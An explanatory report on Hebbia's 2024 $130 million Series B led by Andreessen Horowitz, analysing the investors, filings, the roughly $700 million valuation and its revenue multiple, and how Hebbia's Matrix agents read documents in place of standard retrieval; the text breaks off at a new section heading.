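# Hebbia's $130 million funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz

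## What did Hebbia raise, when and from whom?

Hebbia is a New York company whose AI software reads large sets of documents for investment firms, banks and law firms. On 8 July 2024 it announced that it had raised $130 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a large American venture capital firm also known as a16z, led the round. Index Ventures, which had backed Hebbia before, also invested, as did Google Ventures (the venture fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet) and the billionaire technology investor Peter Thiel.

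George Sivulka, Hebbia's founder and chief executive, gave the amount and named the four investors in *Hebbia raises $130M Series B led by a16z* (2024), on the company's website. The law firm Fenwick has published the same amount and investors. This is some confirmation, but hardly independent, because Fenwick represented Hebbia in the deal and is listed among its customers in Index Ventures' *Hebbia Raises $130M in Series B Funding*.

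Hebbia's main product is Matrix, which looks like a spreadsheet. Each row holds a document, each column holds a question, and agents (language models that carry out a task in several steps) fill the cells with answers and citations. Alex Immerman, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who announced the investment, described it this way in *Investing in Hebbia* (2024). Much of the demand comes from people who have to review a data room, the secure store of documents that a seller opens to possible buyers of a company. Sivulka gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023, when asset managers used the software to trace their exposure to regional banks across millions of documents. Besides Fenwick, Index Ventures named the US Air Force, the investment bank Centerview Partners and the private equity firm Charlesbank as customers, and quoted Sivulka's figure that 30% of the fifty largest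 asset managers used the product.

### How a venture round works

The $130 million was Hebbia's Series B, one of the venture rounds in which a young private company sells new shares to professional investors. Most companies raise several rounds as they grow, starting with a small seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. One investor, the lead, negotiates the terms, which the others mostly accept, and usually puts in the most money. The lead often gets a board seat as well. Immerman took one at Hebbia, and Nasdaq Private Market's *Hebbia Stock*, a company profile on a marketplace for private shares, lists him as a director with Mike Volpi of Index Ventures.

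Investors usually state the price of a round as a valuation of the whole company. The pre-money valuation excludes the new investment, and the post-money valuation includes it. If investors put $20 million into a company with a pre-money valuation of $80 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million and the new investors own a fifth of the company. Investors usually compare a software company's valuation with its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day. Dividing the valuation by ARR gives the revenue multiple, a rough measure of how much growth the investors are paying for in advance.

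Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Forge's *Hebbia IPO*, a profile from another marketplace for private shares, lists a price of $32.15 for each Series B share and a standard set of rights. The shares pay no dividend. If another company bought Hebbia, a Series B investor could either take back $32.15 a share before ordinary shareholders received anything, or convert each preferred share into one ordinary share and divide the proceeds with everyone else, but not both. Investors would therefore convert unless the sale price was so low that an ordinary share would receive less than $32.15.

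### From a browser extension to a Series A

Sivulka founded Hebbia in August 2020, after a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in applied physics at Stanford. The usual story is that he dropped out of a Stanford doctorate to do it, but the details vary. Hebbia (2022) called him a PhD dropout who had embarked on a doctorate in artificial intelligence. Index Ventures' *Hebbia*, published the same month, says he was "about to start" one in computational neuroscience in 2019. Marks (2024), in *Hebbia*, a profile for Contrary Research, gives two versions. In one passage Sivulka almost entered a programme in electrical engineering, and in another he took leave from his PhD studies. He evidently gave up a doctorate for the company, but it is unclear how far he had got with it.

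Accounts of where the idea came from differ less. Colleagues in a Stanford neuroscience lab had introduced Sivulka to transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, and he wondered whether they could imitate how human memory retrieves things. Friends of his in finance were spending 100-hour weeks searching through deal documents. According to Index Ventures, he spent a weekend building a replacement for Ctrl-F, the browser's search command, that answered questions about a web page instead of matching keywords. Marks adds that Sivulka trained the first prototype on a single type of document, a regulatory filing of more than 400 pages that investment bankers read by hand, and showed it to a few bankers at Morgan Stanley's Menlo Park office. It then spread to people he had never dealt with. Hebbia released the tool as a Chrome extension in October 2020. Law students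 and financial analysts liked it but wanted to search their own private files, and Hebbia made that its business.

Most accounts name Sivulka as the only founder. AlleyWatch (2024), a news site that covers New York start-ups, names two more, Lukas Schmit and Tim Lupo. Index Ventures also wrote of Hebbia's "founders", without naming the others.

The seed money is poorly documented. StartupIntros (2020), a database of start-up deals, records a seed round of $1 million on 1 October 2020, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator, among the individual backers. The true sum was probably larger. Index Ventures also took part, along with Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and the AI researchers Pieter Abbeel and Raquel Urtasun. Forge's records also suggest a larger sum. They show two blocks of Series A shares, worth about $3.6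 million together, at $0.58 and $2.11 a share, when the main block cost $7.05. Investors usually get such low prices when they have lent money or paid in advance and then receive their shares at the next round, on the cheaper terms they agreed at the start. If that happened here, Hebbia's first backers had put in roughly $3.6 million by 2022.

In September 2022 Hebbia announced a $30 million Series A, which Volpi led for Index Ventures. Radical Ventures also invested, as did Jerry Yang, a founder of Yahoo, and Ram Shriram, one of Google's first investors. Thiel was already an investor and adviser. Hebbia still described itself as a search company and planned to spend the money on engineers and its search engine. It had 15 employees by Marks's count.

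The Series A share records at Forge and Nasdaq Private Market both add up to a little over $28 million, somewhat less than the announced figure. The announced figure for the Series B also exceeded the recorded one, by a much larger amount.

### The filing, the leak and the announcement

News of the Series B came out in stages over about two months. An American company that sells shares privately normally has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, within 15 days of the first sale. The notice, Form D, gives the amount the company wants to raise, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It does not give a valuation, and the company need not name the investors.

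Hebbia filed a notice of the sale in May 2024. AlleyWatch reported on 28 June that, according to the filing, Hebbia had sold $92 million of a planned $100 million to nineteen investors. Nasdaq Private Market lists $92.96 million on 29 April 2024, almost certainly for the same sale. That date fits the May filing, because a first sale on 29 April would have made the notice due by the middle of May.

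According to Legal IT Insider's *AI search startup Hebbia raises $130m Series B*, the technology news site TechCrunch first reported the round in June, putting it at close to $100 million based partly on the filing. Hebbia announced the round on 8 July and gave the total as $130 million.

The widely repeated valuation of roughly $700 million comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Hebbia Raises $130 Million to Help Firms Parse Data* (2024), which attributed it to one anonymous person familiar with the matter. Sivulka's post gives no valuation, and Immerman's post for the lead investor gives neither the valuation nor the size of the round. Sivulka reported that revenue had grown fifteenfold in eighteen months, that headcount had grown fivefold and that Hebbia accounted for more than 2% of OpenAI's daily volume. SiliconANGLE's *Hebbia reels in $130M for its AI search platform* (2024) noted that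 he did not disclose the starting revenue.

The best-known facts about the round come from three places. Hebbia stated the $130 million figure and named the investors. The $92 million, the $100 million target and the count of nineteen investors come from a notice to a regulator, which a company has good reason to get right. The $700 million figure originally came from an anonymous source.

The regulator's notice and the announcement differ by about $37 million. Part of the gap arose because the round was still open in May, with about $7 million left to sell under Hebbia's original plan. The other $30 million is harder to explain. Forge, which works from the certificates of incorporation that companies file, lists 3,110,294 Series B shares, worth almost exactly $100 million at $32.15 each. These certificates set out how many shares a company may issue, so the $100 million is probably an upper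 limit, not the amount Hebbia received. To raise $130 million at the same price, Hebbia would have needed about 930,000 more shares than Forge lists.

Hebbia may have enlarged the round once the news was out and demand was strong, and Forge may have missed the later paperwork. Some of the money may instead have gone to employees or early backers who sold shares they already held. Companies sometimes include such sales in the headline figure, although the sales create no new shares and bring the company no cash. An amended notice could help settle the matter, since the SEC's rules call for one when a company raises the target of a continuing offering by more than 10%, but no published account of the round cites one. The figure to use for the round is $130 million, since the company announced it and no source contradicts it outright, but a regulatory filing supports only about $93 million of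 it.

Hebbia named four investors, but the filing counted nineteen. Some of the other fifteen may be earlier backers who bought a little more stock to keep their share of the company from shrinking. Others may be separate funds of the named firms, since each fund that buys shares can count as an investor.

Two weeks after the announcement, Index Ventures wrote that Hebbia would spend the money on research, more software engineers and expansion into new industries. Law was the obvious candidate because, as Marks notes, Hebbia had hired Ryan Samii, a former corporate lawyer, as head of legal that May and was building a sales team for law firms.

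### Conflicting dates and later money

Sources give different dates for the round. Nasdaq Private Market lists 29 April 2024, which is probably the date of the first sale of shares. Forge lists 27 June 2024, and Collective Liquidity, a firm that buys shares in private companies, also lists June. These dates are all compatible with an announcement on 8 July, because investors often sign and pay weeks before a company announces a round.

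Two later dates are wrong. PremierAlts, a site that tracks private companies, puts Hebbia's last funding in January 2025, and an investment profile titled *Hebbia* dates the Series B to 15 December 2025. Both give the same $130 million raise and $700 million valuation, so neither describes a new round. The dates may only reflect when someone last updated the entries.

Hebbia seems to have raised more money since. In February 2026 the Presight–Shorooq Fund I, a $100 million fund from the United Arab Emirates, listed Hebbia among its first five investments in a press release carried by Wamda (2026). Sharikat Mubasher's *Presight-Shorooq $100mn global AI innovation fund backs five startups* (2026) gave amounts of between $1 million and $6 million for each of the other four companies, but for Hebbia mentioned only "an undisclosed round". The job site Built In lists a "Series B-II" for Hebbia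 in the same month. The label suggests an extension of the 2024 round rather than a full Series C, though Built In is thin evidence for that. Given the fund's size and its other investments, it probably did not put a very large amount into Hebbia. Other investors may have joined the round, but any amounts they contributed are unknown.

Whatever happened in February 2026 did not produce a new public valuation. In July 2026, Forge still listed the Series B as Hebbia's last round. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, has a profile of Hebbia that includes a revenue estimate for August 2026. The profile mentions the Emirati fund but still bases Hebbia's valuation on the July 2024 round.

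Sacra puts Hebbia's total funding at $161.1 million, as Marks did in 2024. AlleyWatch's count of $123.1 million after the May filing implies that Hebbia raised $31.1 million before the Series B, and adding the announced $130 million gives $161.1 million. Forge gives a total of $249.71 million, but the rounds it lists add up to only about $128 million, so that total is best ignored. The $161.1 million relies on Hebbia's own figure of $130 million and leaves out whatever the company raised in 2026.

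## How was Hebbia valued at $700 million, and was the price high?

The $700 million almost certainly includes the new money, so investors valued Hebbia at about $570 million before the round. Hebbia reportedly had $13 million of annual recurring revenue at the time, which put the valuation at about 54 times revenue. Other AI companies raised money at similar multiples in 2024, and the leading ones still do. Listed software companies can trade at a fraction of that, and at their multiples Hebbia would need several years of fast growth to be worth $700 million.

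### Before or after the new money?

Bloomberg Law did not say whether its figure of roughly $700 million included the $130 million raised. If the figure included the new money (a post-money valuation), Hebbia was worth about $570 million before the round, and the Series B investors bought about 18.6% of it. If not, Hebbia was worth about $830 million after the round, and they bought about 15.7%.

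The share records suggest that the $700 million valuation includes the new money. Forge gives a post-money valuation of $673.92 million but counts only $100 million of new money, which implies a pre-money valuation of $573.92 million. Adding the announced $130 million gives about $704 million. Marks gives similar figures of $580 million before the round and $710 million after it. If $700 million were the pre-money valuation, investors would have paid about $39 a share, but Forge lists a price of $32.15.

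Collective Liquidity, which puts the valuation at $674 million, explains that such figures usually come from multiplying the price of the newest preferred share by the company's total number of shares, including those that would exist if all stock options and similar rights were exercised. Dividing Forge's valuation by the $32.15 share price gives about 21 million shares. This count may be slightly off, because the same method gives 18.9 million shares after the Series A but only 17.9 million just before the Series B. A growing company that pays its staff partly in stock options would normally have more shares after two years. An error of that size would shift the valuation by 5% or 6%, which is too little to support the pre-money reading.

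The $30 million missing from the share records makes little difference to the valuation. If Hebbia issued new shares for it, the post-money valuation was about $704 million. If the investors bought existing shares from employees or early backers, the valuation stayed at $674 million and the investors owned 19.3% of the company after the deal. A person familiar with the deal could have described either figure as roughly $700 million.

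The share price had also risen about 4.6-fold in around two years, from the $7.05 that investors in the main block of the Series A paid in 2022.

### What an ordinary share is worth

A headline valuation prices every share the same as the newest preferred share. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares or options on them, which are worth less because preferred shareholders are paid first if the company sells for a low price.

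Suppose another company bought Hebbia for $300 million. An equal split among 21 million shares would give $14.31 each. But on the terms that Forge lists, the Series B investors, who hold 15% of the shares, would do better to take back the $32.15 a share they paid. They would collect $100 million, a third of the money, and the other 17.9 million shares would get about $11.20 each.

The finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured the effect of such terms in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), using a sample of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They collected the rights of each class of share from the companies' legal filings and modeled what each class would receive in outcomes ranging from a cheap sale to a successful stock market listing. They then found the company value at which the latest investors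 had paid a fair price for their shares, and used it to price the other shares.

Reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's values, and for 14 companies they were more than double. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average. Almost half the companies, 65 of the 135, fell below $1 billion after the correction. Some of the gap came from unusually generous terms. About 15% of the companies had guaranteed their latest investors a minimum return in a stock market listing, and 30% had promised to pay them before all other shareholders. The payments company Square, for example, sold preferred shares at $15.46 in 2014 and listed at $9 the following year. Holders of those preferred shares received extra stock to make up for the drop, at the other shareholders' expense.

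Hebbia's terms, as Forge lists them, look milder, and the Series A and Series B rank equally. Forge's summary does not cover guarantees or vetoes on a listing, so Hebbia may have granted some, but nothing suggests it did. The gap is therefore probably smaller than Gornall and Strebulaev's average. At that average, a reported $700 million would correspond to about $470 million, or 36 times ARR.

Their method cannot show whether Andreessen Horowitz overpaid, because it assumes that the latest investors paid a fair price. But it helps explain why professional investors will accept a high headline price. With Series A and Series B holders ranking equally, a sale of Hebbia for about $160 million, less than a quarter of the headline value, would be enough to return the Series B money in full. Employees with options have no such protection. If the company lists on a stock exchange, the investors'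 preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones, and they lose the protection too.

### Was 50 times revenue normal?

The $13 million figure comes from TechCrunch, whose headline and opening lines Forge reproduces. Hebbia's announcement does not include it. Sacra and Marks both calculate a multiple of about 54, but they start from the same $13 million, so their agreement is not further evidence for it. The multiple is about 44 on the pre-money valuation of $570 million.

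TechCrunch also said that 50 times ARR was "becoming the norm for AI startups", especially those with millions in profitable revenue early on. Several sources provide comparisons for testing this claim. Marks compared Hebbia with two rivals, Harvey, a legal AI company, and Glean, which sells search across all of a company's software. Buchanan's *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (2026) reports figures for the AI 100, a list of leading private AI companies, and for the Cloud 100, the list of private cloud software companies that it replaced. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) covers the largest model developers. Aspiring for Intelligence's *What's Happening in the Private AI Tech Markets?* gives two listed companies as examples, ServiceTitan, which makes software for building trades, and PagerDuty, which alerts engineers when computer systems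 fail.

| Company or group | Valuation divided by yearly revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbia, July 2024 | 54 | Marks |
| Harvey, 2024 | 54 | Marks |
| Glean, 2024 | 67 | Marks |
| Cloud 100, at its 2021 peak | 34 | Buchanan |
| AI 100 average, November 2026 | 57 | Buchanan |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | 42 | PitchBook |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | about 27 | PitchBook |
| ServiceTitan (listed) | under 10 | Aspiring for Intelligence |
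| PagerDuty (listed) | 2 | Aspiring for Intelligence |

TechCrunch's remark has remained accurate for the most sought-after companies. In the same month as Hebbia's round, Google Ventures led Harvey's $100 million round at a $1.5 billion valuation, so at least one of Hebbia's investors was paying the same multiple elsewhere. Some prices were even higher by 2026. In *How does the market value an AI harness?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz followed five fast-growing companies from December 2024 to June 2026 and concluded that the multiples of about 100 he had written about in 2021 were back, with roughly three times the growth behind them.

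It is less clear that 50 was normal for AI start-ups in general, because the AI 100 is a list of winners, and a few companies with huge valuations and little revenue can pull up an average. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026) describes the ranking as "part art, part science" and draws its figures from company data and PitchBook. Bessemer, a venture capital firm, helped to check them. Around the time of Hebbia's round, Palazzolo's *AI Valuations May Be Coming Down to Earth*, a newsletter that appears to date from 2024, also reported that AI start-ups' valuations might be falling from their peaks. She measured valuations as multiples of projected revenue, which are lower than multiples of current ARR for any company that expects to grow, so her numbers are not directly comparable with Hebbia's 54.

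Hebbia's price was ordinary for its market, but the whole market may have been too expensive. Start-up prices rose across the board after Hebbia's round. Carta's *State of Private Markets* found that valuations and deal terms moved in founders' favour during 2025, and in October 2026 Kiplinger's *AI Start-Ups Keep Soaring Higher* judged that enthusiasm for AI was ahead of its near-term business prospects.

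Investors defend such multiples by pointing to growth. Companies in the AI 100 increased their ARR by 480% a year on average, and Buchanan divides 57 by 4.8 to get a growth-adjusted multiple of about 12. He compares this with a 2025 median of 20 for the Cloud 100, which seems not to be adjusted for growth. Cloud 100 companies historically grew by 55% to 100% a year, and adjusting for that would give a figure between 20 and 36, making the AI companies look cheaper still. The measure's weakness is that it assumes last year's growth will continue. Whether Hebbia deserved a multiple of 54 therefore depends heavily on how fast it was growing in mid-2024.

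### The fifteenfold growth claim

If ARR was $13 million in July 2024, the fifteenfold growth Hebbia announced would put it at about $870,000 eighteen months earlier, at the start of 2023. Outside estimates fit this reasonably well. Sacra puts 2022 revenue at about $466,000. The start-up database of madri+d, a Madrid research foundation, lists $2.3 million for 2023 after growth of 360%, which implies $500,000 for 2022. The two estimates may draw on the same source, but both are compatible with Hebbia taking in about half a million dollars during 2022 and ending the year with subscriptions worth somewhat more. If anything, the announced growth looks low, since growth from $466,000 to $13 million would be 28-fold.

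Sacra's estimate for 2023 is $10 million, while madri+d's is $2.3 million. They could both be roughly right if Sacra's figure is ARR at the end of the year and madri+d's is revenue for the whole year. If Hebbia's ARR had risen at a steady percentage rate from $870,000 to $10 million during 2023, its revenue for the year would have been only about $3.7 million, or less if most of the new contracts came late in the year.

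The fifteenfold figure is plausible, but Hebbia started from almost no revenue. Immerman wrote of "the first 18 months of commercialization", so the period in Hebbia's claim seems to cover nearly all the time it had been selling a product. A few large customers can quickly multiply revenue from such a small base.

Fifteenfold growth in eighteen months is about sixfold a year, or roughly 500% annual growth. On Buchanan's method, this would bring Hebbia's multiple of 54 down to about 11, slightly better than the AI 100 average. The result is much worse using Sacra's estimates for the year of the round. Sacra estimates that ARR grew 70%, from $10 million at the end of 2023 to $17 million at the end of 2024, and dividing 54 by 0.7 gives 77. If Sacra is right, most of the rapid growth was over by the time Andreessen Horowitz invested. However, the 2023 figure is only an estimate, and the investors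 would have seen the monthly accounts.

Hebbia's reported profitability is also hard to check. Marks says that Hebbia was profitable while it was pitching to investors, which probably means early 2024. By July it had perhaps 75 employees, based on the 15 it had in September 2022 and the fivefold growth it announced. ARR of $13 million comes to about $173,000 per employee, which had to cover New York salaries, rent and a substantial bill from OpenAI. Hebbia could still have been profitable a few months earlier, with fewer staff. Customers who pay a year in advance can also increase a young company's bank balance while it is losing money in the accounting sense. Neither TechCrunch's headline nor Marks's profile specifies whether Hebbia was profitable in accounting terms or only in cash terms.

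### How many users does $13 million represent?

Hebbia sells yearly access to its software by the seat, with one seat per user. Danny Wheller, a Hebbia vice president, gave the prices in Ballvé's interview for Sacra, *Danny Wheller, VP of Business & Strategy at Hebbia*. A Professional seat starts at $10,000 a year and lets the user build agents and connect outside data services. A Lite seat starts at $3,000 to $3,500 and is for people who run agents that others have built.

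At those prices, $13 million would pay for 1,300 Professional seats or about 4,300 Lite seats. With three Lite seats for every Professional one, it would pay for about 2,700 seats in total. Wheller gave these prices after the round, but they were probably not very different in 2024. Marks cites a customer, a director at the software company SkyKick, who put the price at about $15,000 a licence but whose ten licences cost $100,000 in total.

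So Hebbia had between one and four thousand paying users, and the $700 million valuation was at least $160,000 per user. Hebbia claimed that 30% of the fifty largest asset managers, or 15 firms, used its product. Some of these firms employ thousands of people, so most of their staff evidently did not have a seat. That left plenty of room to sell more seats, but it also suggests that many customers were still trying the software in small teams.

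Hebbia's seat prices are high for software but low compared with the pay of the people who use it. Glean charges roughly $20 a month, according to Ballvé, so one Professional seat costs as much as about 40 Glean seats. A former analyst told Marks that summarising a data room on one page had taken about ten hours by hand and took two with Matrix. If an analyst costs a firm $100 an hour, the software would have to save 100 hours a year to cover the price of a Professional seat. At eight hours saved per data room, that is 12 or 13 data rooms. A busy private equity analyst could plausibly reach that number but an occasional user could not, which is presumably why Hebbia offers the cheaper seat.

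### What growth did the price require?

Investors in a Series B expect the company's multiple to fall as it matures, so revenue has to grow much faster than the valuation. If Hebbia eventually trades at 10 times ARR, about the same multiple as ServiceTitan, it would need $70 million of ARR to still be worth $700 million. It would need $210 million to be worth three times as much, a return a venture fund might hope for at this stage. ARR would have to grow 40% a year to go from $13 million to $70 million in five years, and 74% a year to reach $210 million.

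In practice investors need more than this, because each later round issues new shares and shrinks their stake. If Hebbia sold 20% of itself in each of two further rounds, the Series B investors would keep 64% of their original stake. To triple their money, they would then need the company to be worth about $3.3 billion. At the same multiple, that would require $328 million of ARR, or growth of 91% a year for five years.

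Reaching $70 million in revenue would take 7,000 Professional users or about 23,000 Lite users, and $210 million would take three times as many. The large banks, asset managers and law firms have enough analysts and lawyers for that. If Hebbia kept a higher multiple, such as 20 times ARR, all of the revenue targets would halve.

### Why Andreessen Horowitz invested

In his post, Immerman made the investors' case without giving revenue or growth rates. He argued that software had so far helped professionals do their jobs, and that AI agents would soon do the jobs for them, a change he called "Software-as-a-Service to Service-as-a-Software". If he is right, Hebbia competes for the money that firms spend on analysts' salaries, which is far more than they spend on software, and ordinary software multiples are a poor guide to what it could be worth.

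His second argument was that people in finance needed a product closer to a spreadsheet than a chat window, with sources they could check. Most AI applications in 2024 were chat windows, which required carefully worded questions and gave long answers that users could not easily trust. Immerman also saw early network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Employees built their own templates in Matrix and passed them to colleagues.

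He based the rest of his case on customers. Several had told the firm that analyses now took two or three minutes instead of two or three hours. One feared that staff would leave if it removed the software. Others had signed up only six months earlier and were surprised by how much the product had improved since. He added that Hebbia had found customers outside finance, including in manufacturing and pharmaceuticals.

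These are good reasons to like the company, but they are weak support for a particular price. The customers are anonymous, and an investor announcing a deal has no reason to quote unhappy ones. The saving that Marks's analyst described, from ten hours to two, is useful but much smaller than a drop from hours to minutes. Immerman's first argument matters most for the valuation, but in 2024 it was a forecast. Hebbia still charged by the seat, as software companies do, rather than for finished work.

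Investors could make a more cautious case that does not depend on agents replacing analysts. Marks cites a projection that the market for enterprise search, software that finds information inside companies, will reach $12.2 billion by 2032. Hebbia could reach $210 million of ARR with less than 2% of that market.

### The case against the price

Recurring revenue deserves a high multiple because customers keep renewing, and the main problem was that Hebbia had barely had time to show that its customers would. If ARR was under $1 million at the start of 2023, nearly all of the contracts behind the $13 million were less than eighteen months old, and many had probably never come up for renewal.

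Sacra's *Hebbia ARR Driven by Pilots* argues that much of the ARR was probably from pilot contracts, which customers sign to test a product. It infers this from Hebbia's expensive seats, extensive setup, and use of former bankers and lawyers to help each customer get started, rather than from the contracts themselves. Plenty of successful software companies sell in the same way. The staff who help customers do add costs, however. Wheller confirmed to Ballvé that Hebbia has a services component, and income that depends on people's time is usually less profitable than income from software alone, so a dollar of it is worth less to an investor.

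Hebbia also depended on the financial industry for most of its revenue. Sacra lists this among the main risks, since a bad year for banks and asset managers could reduce both renewals and new sales. It also warns that as language models get better at handling long documents, finding information in those documents becomes less valuable, and Hebbia would have to justify its seat prices in other ways.

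The price was normal for a fast-growing AI company in 2024 but high for the results Hebbia had shown. Another year of sixfold revenue growth would have taken ARR to nearly $80 million and made the price easy to defend, but growth was slower. Sacra estimates that ARR had reached $48 million by August 2026, about one-fifteenth of the 2024 valuation. At that level, the investors still needed a higher revenue multiple than ServiceTitan's to break even, though a much lower one than they had paid.

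## How does Hebbia's software read documents?

Hebbia's software fills the grid in Matrix by splitting a request into small questions and having language models read the documents for each one. Earlier versions searched for a few relevant passages instead, but Hebbia changed the method because search kept failing on harder questions. The company has explained most of the process in its blog posts, but much less about Iterative Source Decomposition (ISD), the name it now gives its core technology.

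### From a request to a finished document

Users upload files or connect their firm's file storage, such as SharePoint or Box. They can add company filings, earnings calls and data from services such as PitchBook and S&P Capital IQ. The software converts everything into text that a language model can use. This is easy for a typed contract but hard for a scanned page, or for a table, where a number means little without its row and column headings. Hebbia upgraded this step in April 2026 to handle tables, charts and scans better (Hebbia, 2026). In a post on costs, Hebbia explains that it uses a vision model, which can read images, only for pages that contain images, and a model without vision for the rest.

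The software then splits the request into questions. In *Divide and Conquer*, two Hebbia engineers, Haarmann and Zhang (2025), describe a user who asks which of the big technology companies is most profitable. An agent fetches the latest financial filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which become the rows of the grid. It then adds a column with a question about each company's profit. Once the cells are full, it compares them and writes an answer.

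Until late 2024 a single agent did all of this, calling one tool after another until it had an answer. By then some grids had thousands of rows and dozens of columns. The agent mixed up its tools, and the few cells it needed got lost among everything else in its context window, the text a language model can take in at once. Hebbia replaced it with an orchestrator, an agent that only plans and delegates. The orchestrator sends a written objective to a subagent, which does one kind of work, such as reading the grid, and reports back. Another agent writes the final response. Haarmann and Zhang report that the new design nearly eliminated the tool errors, but they give no figures.

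Hebbia's research agent, Deeper Research, works similarly. If a user wants the revenue of two companies, the orchestrator assigns each company to a separate group of agents, which return only the result. Another agent only condenses what the others find. In Hebbia's own tests, it shortened the text by more than 90%, which saves space but could remove a detail that matters later. The agent that writes the report often cannot fit all the research into its context window, so it writes one section at a time, using the earlier sections as context.

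According to Hebbia's *Introducing Matrix 2.0*, Matrix can now also turn its analysis into a memo, a slide deck or a financial model, and users can see where each number came from. A private equity analyst could therefore start with a data room and end with a draft memo for the committee that approves investments.

### Where search fails

The standard way to question a large set of documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds the passages most similar to a question and gives only those to a language model. Hebbia's *RAG Architecture* describes the usual steps. The software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model also turns the question into a vector, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it.

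A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means the two texts have little in common. The language model then receives the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten of them, and writes an answer.

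RAG is cheap, and it works well when a single passage contains the answer in words similar to the question. Hebbia's first product, in 2020, was even simpler. It searched by meaning and returned passages without writing an answer. Hebbia's *Goodbye, RAG* says that when someone asked for Pepsi's 2022 revenue, the search returned passages about revenue from many companies and years, because filings usually state revenue without repeating the company's name. Hebbia solved this problem by building a RAG system that first separated the part of the question that identified the document (Pepsi, 2022) from the part that identified the passage (revenue).

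RAG still failed on other questions, including those whose answers are spread across a whole document. Hebbia gives the example of an American company's annual report. Page 30 might show a healthy "adjusted EBITDA", a measure of profit that leaves out costs the company regards as exceptional, while a footnote on page 115 shows how large those costs were. A question about profit resembles page 30 much more than the footnote, so RAG may return a correct but misleading number.

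Search also struggles when the answer depends on something being absent. Suppose a buyer wants to know which of a company's contracts lack a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party leave if someone buys the company. The search returns the ten closest passages from each contract, whether or not any of them is such a clause. If none is, the clause could still be in the rest of the contract, which the language model doesn't receive. Hebbia gives the example of a user who asks what loopholes a confidentiality agreement has. A loophole is often a missing sentence, so there is no obvious text to search for.

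Legal documents pose a further problem because their clauses refer to one another. One clause may apply only if a condition in a second clause is met, and the second may use a term defined in a third. The software cannot search for the third clause until it has read the second.

Hebbia claims that RAG fails on more than 84% of user queries in finance but does not explain how it measured this. The criticism applies best to the simplest form of RAG. hamel.dev's *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead* agrees that the basic method of 2023 deserves its bad reputation, but argues that retrieval matters more than ever. Newer search models can follow instructions, and giving a language model all the text for every question remains expensive. A RAG system that searches repeatedly, using what it finds to choose the next search, could also follow a chain of clauses, but it would still have trouble proving that a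 clause is missing.

### Having a model read everything

Hebbia's replacement uses language models to choose the relevant text. Hebbia describes five steps for answering a question about one document:

1. The software divides the document into chunks that are smaller than a context window, keeping related material together.
2. Language models go through all the chunks in parallel and pick out the parts that matter for the question.
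3. A model reads the selected parts together and writes a single answer.
4. The software works backwards from the answer to the text that supports it, and highlights that text for the user.
5. Automatic checks throughout the process look for invented answers, partly by using the probabilities the model gave to its own words, since low probabilities can be a sign of guessing.

This helps with the annual report because a language model that reads page 115 can recognise that a large exceptional cost matters to a question about profit, even if the wording is different. The software can also use more passages when a question needs them, whereas a simple RAG system retrieves a fixed number. If models have read every chunk of a contract without finding a change-of-control clause, the software can reasonably report that the contract has none.

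The method can still miss things in the second step. A model that sees only one chunk may leave out a definition that looks unimportant but changes the meaning of a clause in another chunk. The model that writes the answer then never sees the definition. Some of Hebbia's marketing obscures this. In a comparison with its rival Rogo, Hebbia claims that its technology "processes documents whole", but in a post on costs it says that it feeds the model "only the relevant subset". Both can be true if one set of models reads everything and the model that writes the answer sees only a selection.

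Chunking is less necessary than it was because current Claude models include one with a context window of a million tokens. A token is a piece of a word, and Anthropic's *Pricing* equates 1,000 tokens with roughly 750 English words. More than thirty contracts of 30,000 tokens, or about 22,500 words each, would fit in that window, so a single contract no longer needs to be divided. A data room with 500 such contracts would still need chunking.

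To answer a question about several documents, Hebbia picks out the relevant parts of each and has a model read them together. It can also read a full grid, selecting the relevant cells and writing one answer with citations. This lets Matrix summarise thousands of documents, more than any model could process at once, but an error in a cell can carry over into the summary.

When Hebbia published *Goodbye, RAG*, some time before June 2025, it was still using conventional search and filters to find the right documents to read, and called itself "grossly unsatisfied" with its progress. This limitation hardly matters in a data room, where the user can load every file, but it matters a lot when someone asks a question about everything a bank has ever stored.

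The software looks for supporting text after writing the answer, so a highlighted sentence shows that the document supports the answer. It does not prove that the model relied on that sentence, or that no other sentence contradicts the answer. Still, a reader can check a number in seconds, which is most of what an analyst needs.

### What is Iterative Source Decomposition?

The five steps in *Goodbye, RAG* are the fullest account of how Hebbia reads a document, but the post never uses the name Iterative Source Decomposition. Hebbia's later posts use the name but mostly describe what the technology achieves. Danny Wheller, the Hebbia vice president, told Sacra that the company built it to get around the narrow context windows and chunking of traditional RAG. Hebbia describes the technology as an audit trail from a claim to the exact quotation behind it, and says it works with models from OpenAI,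 Anthropic or Google. Hebbia's *Top 8 Rogo Competitors for Finance Teams* says the technology breaks down complex questions across entire sets of documents and returns answers with a citation for each sentence.

ISD is most likely a brand name for the five steps or a later version of them. "Source decomposition" fits the division of documents into parts, and "iterative" suggests that the software goes over them more than once. Hebbia seems never to have published how many passes the software makes, how it decides when to stop, or how much each step adds to accuracy. The general approach is sensible, but without these details outsiders cannot tell whether ISD contains anything that a competent rival could not build.

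### Several models at once

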